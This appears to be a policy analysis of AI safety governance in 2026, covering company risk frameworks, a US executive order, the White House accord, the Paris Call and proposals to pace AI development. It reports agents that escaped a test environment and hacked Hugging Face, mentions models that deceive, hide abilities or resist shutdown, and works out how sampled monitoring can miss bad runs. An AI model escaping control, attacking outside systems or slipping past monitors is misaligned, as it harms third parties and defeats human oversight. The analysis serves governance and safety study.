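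The Critical rating led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's tool use, apply the strictest security rules and restrict the release. OpenAI might have done some of this after the July attack anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay the rating caused.

In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised to rewrite the framework to cover training as well as release, and to involve outside organisations. Two weeks later, it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra. Rewriting the framework was sensible after a failure that OpenAI had not foreseen in the old version, but a company that revises its rules while a model is pending release has an obvious temptation to fit the rules to the model.

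### Who assesses the risks at OpenAI

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on that story, was updated to include OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

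The two accounts agree that senior staff in different groups now handle different risks, but disagree about whether this amounts to ending the team. Splitting the work may bring more expertise to each subject, but the risks can combine, so somebody has to consider them together. If Jain has the staff and authority to do this, the reorganisation may matter little.

### A threshold crossed by forecast

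Anthropic next had difficulty applying its threshold for automated AI research, the danger that METR had said might justify an indefinite pause. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or progress in AI could double in speed, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with AI doing the research, and seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring:

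9 × 9 = 81-fold

That is much more than twice the gain, because each year's progress multiplies the last. Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice after February. In July it decided that AI could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much. This change fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

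METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August assessment. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year and a factor of two gives an 81-fold gain, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

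On 9 November, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. Counting forecasts makes sense, since the research behind a trend is already finished by the time the trend is visible, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

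Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to have safeguards for the next level or pause. In November 2026 the company said that it was "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 commits it to keep detailed records of AI development and have AI check them for threats, to test its models' alignment systematically, and to pursue ambitious security research, but does not commit it to stop. Its promise to delay while in the lead would apply only if no competitor were close, which Anthropic could hardly claim with OpenAI training comparable models. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review, because that duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic has not named one.

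Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nothing in its policy clearly required the pause. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December but still listed version 3.4 as current, so the written rules had not changed since July.

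## New voluntary pledges in 2026: the White House accord and the Paris Call

President Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and by the end of 2025 he was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. Two months later, the Trump administration set up its own scheme for examining such models. The scheme created no legal duty for developers, and neither did the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

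### Government testing before release

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. It has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold set for that test.
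2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic had similarly released Mythos first to organisations that maintain important software. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for only one afternoon would still comply.

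An earlier, more demanding draft would have asked developers to make covered models available up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

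The difference between 30 and 90 days is large at the speed companies now work. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August and released the model on 3 September. A full 30-day review starting with that warning would have ended on 6 September, and a 90-day review on 5 November.

The scheme covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but had only mediocre hacking ability would not count as a covered model, and the order includes no test of whether a model might escape its developer's control. Another section requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That section does not cover a model that breaks in without being told to, as happened at Hugging Face the following month.

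### Whether voluntary review could become licensing

A developer can skip the review without breaking any rule. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so that section cannot be used to create the kind of licence Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.

Opponents of licensing still have some reason to worry. The order creates a test, a threshold and a group of officials to apply them, which is much of what a licensing authority would need. The law firm Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could provide a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight", and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. But officials cannot refuse a release, and Congress would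 probably have to pass a law to give them that power.

A review can also become compulsory in practice, because a company that wants government contracts or fears the president's displeasure may not feel free to decline. Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced an August letter in which five Democratic senators questioned the scheme. They complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque and that the administration had responded haphazardly to recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If companies can't predict what will provoke the government, they have more reason to submit every model.

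Secrecy seems to me a more immediate problem than licensing.

On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework he had ordered in June (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the published framework, outsiders could not tell what officials did when a model tested badly. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them or an attacker could learn from them, but much less reason to hide the procedure.

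### Six companies and four layers

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not on the list.

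The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), not the machines far beyond human ability that Bostrom wrote about. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence".

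The accord fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
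- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** Somebody independent of the company assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

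This list of risks does not include loss of control or extinction. The accord does cover parts of the problem. It includes alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its makers intend, and its clause on hacking describes the kind of incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed in the preceding months. But it does not mention the danger of models that copy themselves, hide their abilities or resist being shut down.

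Anthropic was more candid with investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the leaked prospectus for its share sale.

### What an auditor would be checking

The accord's most useful provision is the outside audit, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. However, the auditors only have to check whether a company's controls are operating as intended, and the company decides what those controls are intended to do.

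Suppose a company sets its monitor to examine a random 10 percent of its agents' runs, and three runs go badly wrong. The chance that the monitor sees none of them is:

0.9^3 ≈ 73 percent

The accord requires companies to do some monitoring but does not specify how much is enough. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's monitor was working as intended, however little it covered.

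None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a condition for stopping. All six companies had already promised in the Seoul commitments to observe a condition for stopping. The accord does not cancel that promise, but it suggests that the White House was not interested in reviving it.

### Compared with the commitments of 2023

The accord covers fewer subjects than the commitments companies made to Biden's White House, but it asks for more checking.

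| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 in the end | Six |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; control of physical equipment; self-replication; societal risks such as discrimination | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Main time for checks | Before release | During training and deployment |
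| Who checks | Testers inside and outside the company | An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| Who learns the results | The public, through reports on major new models | The board committee |
| After a bad result | No particular response | The company must fix the problem |
| Future law | Companies meant to keep their promises until regulations replaced them | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

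Checking models during training is an advance. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a promise to test models before release would not have covered how OpenAI contained its agents. The duty to fix problems also fills part of the gap that the Center for AI Safety noticed in 2023, although a company can decide for itself when a problem is fixed.

The loss of public reporting is a step back. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 promises only because companies had published evidence about them. Anyone scoring the accord the same way could confirm that a company had an auditor, but might never learn what the auditor found. California's transparency reports provide some public evidence about companies above the state's revenue threshold.

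A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, as with the 2023 pledges. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Existing laws might still give it some force. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its test environments, so a company that falsely claimed to have working audits could face a similar complaint.

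### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates. Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

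On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
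| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by January anybody can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and they may hire the auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. Stan stresses that the pledges remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

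### A Senate bill blocked on the same day

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews, by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Because there was no vote, the outcome does not show how many senators supported the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing it, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November.

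Legislation, a slower route, was not going well either. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators from the two parties could even introduce a joint bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined Trump and the executives at their media briefing, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

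The accord gave anyone who opposed legislation something to cite. Siméon Campos had predicted in 2023 that voluntary policies would have this effect on politicians. But the timing does not prove that the accord stopped the bill, since Cruz could have objected anyway.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration mainly argues that regulation would slow an industry on which American power depends. In the June order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

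Huang added a commercial argument at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." A company whose models attack third parties will presumably lose customers. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The best argument for this approach is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, and they will meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. A law on audits would have taken far longer to pass and might have been out of date by the time it took effect.

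Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it costs them money. *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a *Newsweek* commentary which argued that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. That remark is unfair, but better evidence for the critics' doubts appeared the same day. Basu notes that, while Altman was on stage presenting new products, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

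If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked the power to make managers listen. The accord offers a sensible remedy by having safety staff and auditors report to independent directors. But those directors might not overrule the chief executive, since OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023.

Huang's commercial argument is also limited because customers can punish a company for an accident they know about, but cannot judge a risk that has not yet caused one. If the worst risks lead to an accident, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start".

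### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call's signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so its testing pledge is even looser than the White House accord's. The alerts could be useful, because European officials had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's blog. The alerts would be more useful if the United States and China took part, as both had at Bletchley three years earlier.

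## Proposals to limit the pace and height of AI capability, 2025 and 2026

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call limits how capable an AI model may become, or how quickly developers may improve it. The 2023 pause letter had called for such a limit without success. A call to ban superintelligence followed in October 2025, and by the end of November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also proposing limits.

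### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The institute's reasons ranged from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction.

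Well over 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, did not sign this one.

The proposed ban has no end date, unlike the six-month pause, but it does not cover ordinary AI. That made it easier to support, but it also means no company has to stop anything until somebody decides its next model would be superintelligent. The institute did not explain how to recognise such a model in advance. A developer that improves its models a little every few months could reach superintelligence without any single step appearing to break the ban. The first condition is also hard to apply, because scientists would have to agree about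 a kind of system nobody had been allowed to build, using theory and evidence from weaker models.

### A draft treaty that counts chips

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Training Kimi K2 took three times the 10^24 limit, and training GPT-4 probably took more than 20 times. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not legally train most of them again.

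The two governments do not trust each other, so much of the draft concerns verification. Members would track AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If somebody hid 16 of them and used 40 percent of their capacity, reaching the upper limit would take:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

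Ten hidden clusters that could work together would need six months, so inspectors would have to find most stray chips, but not all.

Better training methods would gradually undermine the limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop a better algorithm on modest computers. As a last resort, members could destroy AI hardware by force, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in *TIME*.

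Scher and colleagues think the agreement would prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

### Amodei asks for time

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Pacing means choosing how fast AI improves, rather than stopping it. Dario Amodei adopted the term on 12 September.

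In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

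He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. This is a good argument about alignment research, but the pause letter had also asked for shared safety protocols and outside audits. Companies could have started work on both in 2023, and better protocols might have helped OpenAI contain its agents.

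Amodei's plan had three steps, though he did not insist on their order. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally they would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do in banks. External evaluators usually get a finished model for a limited time. An embedded one would also examine how the company trains its models, check whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. For example, an embedded evaluator might have asked why nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the model that escaped.

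Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as Anthropic's evaluators. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic can still redact what the evaluators publish, as it did with METR's October assessment.

### Five elements for a law

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory. Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements.

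The first would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. California's SB 53 ties its main public report to a model's release, which is too late if the model escapes during testing.

The second element is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This power comes close to the licence Altman asked for in 2023. It is stronger than California's vetoed SB 1047, under which the state would have had to take a developer to court. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects officials to face disputed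 judgement calls anyway, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

Embedded evaluators are the third element, and would become compulsory for every frontier company.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by using AI to write code that filters training data. Amodei thinks no company should attempt the extreme version, in which each model would build its successor without any human understanding the process. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much better model before using it to make future models more capable. Evaluators would have that time to find out whether the model is trustworthy.

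The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. If the law did not define "significantly", a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and avoid the wait.

The last element is pacing the frontier itself, and Amodei considers two methods. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to make their technology safer. Amodei suggests that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a halt is warranted. Lifland prefers a cap. An inspector can count chips, whereas deciding whether safeguards are good enough requires the kind of judgement that companies and their critics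 have disputed since 2023.

In most areas, Amodei would let states regulate AI more strictly than the federal government. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Both positions conflict with the White House's attempts to override state rules.

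### How much Anthropic's delays slow AI down

Anthropic announced several delays of its own alongside the essay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. This delay of at least six weeks is separate from its pause on general releases, which will last until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Some reports treated the two as one. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

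As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines that Claude might take six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

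The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can go on using the previous model during each wait. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates how far each measure would push back two milestones:

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
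| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. In the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and train a better model in January than they could have in November.

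Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. The delay may be worthwhile if it makes the next model harder to steal, but it does little to slow AI as a whole.

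### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They wrote that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to build it and lose human control of the future. This statement addresses an extinction-level risk more directly than anything in OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since other safeguards are hard to check once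 monitoring fails.

OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because careful companies would otherwise fall behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

However, the founders do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In 2023 they had at least suggested an international authority with inspectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they also wanted people to set the limits democratically, and the new statement likewise leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no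 limits". His criticism is too harsh on the principle but accurate for now, because the founders have not specified a limit that a company could break.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has suggested what the number might measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester notes the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

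perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a weak model gave them probabilities of 50 and 12.5 percent. The product is 0.0625 and its square root is 0.25, so the perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4. This is the same uncertainty, on average, as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token 50 percent would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. Developers could agree, for example, not to go below 0.7 without first demonstrating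 certain safeguards.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls when a developer finds a method that gets more out of the same chips, while compute stays the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

But perplexity measures only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

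Comparing companies' perplexity scores is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent, for a perplexity of 4. Another company's model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each 50 percent, for a perplexity of 2, even though the probability of the whole word is still 25 percent. Scoring by letter instead of by token would correct this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

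### Four proposals side by side

| | Trigger | Enforcer | Scope | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Any attempt to build superintelligence, until both conditions are met | None named | Superintelligence only | No separate treatment |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or dangerous research | Member governments, with inspections | AI training, research and chips | Leads the coalition with the United States |
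| Amodei | A threshold reached without matching safeguards; a waiting period for much better models | A government agency | Companies at or near the frontier | Export controls now, coordination if possible |
| OpenAI | Successive capability thresholds | None named | Every frontier developer | Covered in principle, like everyone else |

Amodei and OpenAI both want if-then commitments that bind the whole industry, which is what METR's founders hoped for in 2023. The two outside proposals put the burden of proof on developers from the start. Amodei's proposal is the most practical for a single country, because an American agency could enforce it on American companies. It also depends the most on how far behind China is.

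### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

Amodei uses China as an argument against going further. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In his first essay, though, he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. By his estimate, the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down for that long and China did not.

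His answer is to hold China back, and according to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in America would itself slow Chinese companies, which train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal better methods if American companies developed them. This reduces the drawbacks of slowing down, but no one knows by how much.

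Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show that the country was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. The risk is that China could use the talks to catch up. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is useful but much less than an agreement to limit training.

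In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says a pause would be a blunder if development later resumed from a worse position. He has more sympathy for pacing, but complains that "no one knows what that means", so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies. He published this twelve days before Amodei and OpenAI made their proposals. Only Amodei has since specified an enforcer and a number of days.

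### Leaving the companies, or preparing for their products

Yoshua Bengio doubts that safety-minded people should help frontier AI companies at all, and urged them to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026. Amodei's strategy depends on such people. He argues that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its rivals become interested in the practice too. If he is right, a wave of departures could also put pressure on companies, including Anthropic. But those who left would lose the chance to notice problems or stop a release, and less cautious people might replace them. Bengio's advice would be easier to follow if every company already had embedded evaluators.

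In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much AI's effects depend on its capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and its results on open-ended tasks. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

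The case for resilience is strong for misuse. A hacker with a better model does less damage if the targets have already patched their software, and slowing American companies does nothing about models that anyone can already download. The case is weaker for loss of control inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before customers had adopted the models or institutions had time to adapt. Resilience and pacing also help each other, since slower progress would give institutions longer to prepare.

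### A year to agree on a framework

Domestic resilience measures and an American limit on the pace of AI development would not determine what other countries do. In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The advisory body he had appointed in 2023 had no oversight powers. Independent oversight would require governments to give inspectors access to their companies, and the United States and China had not even joined the Paris Call two weeks earlier.
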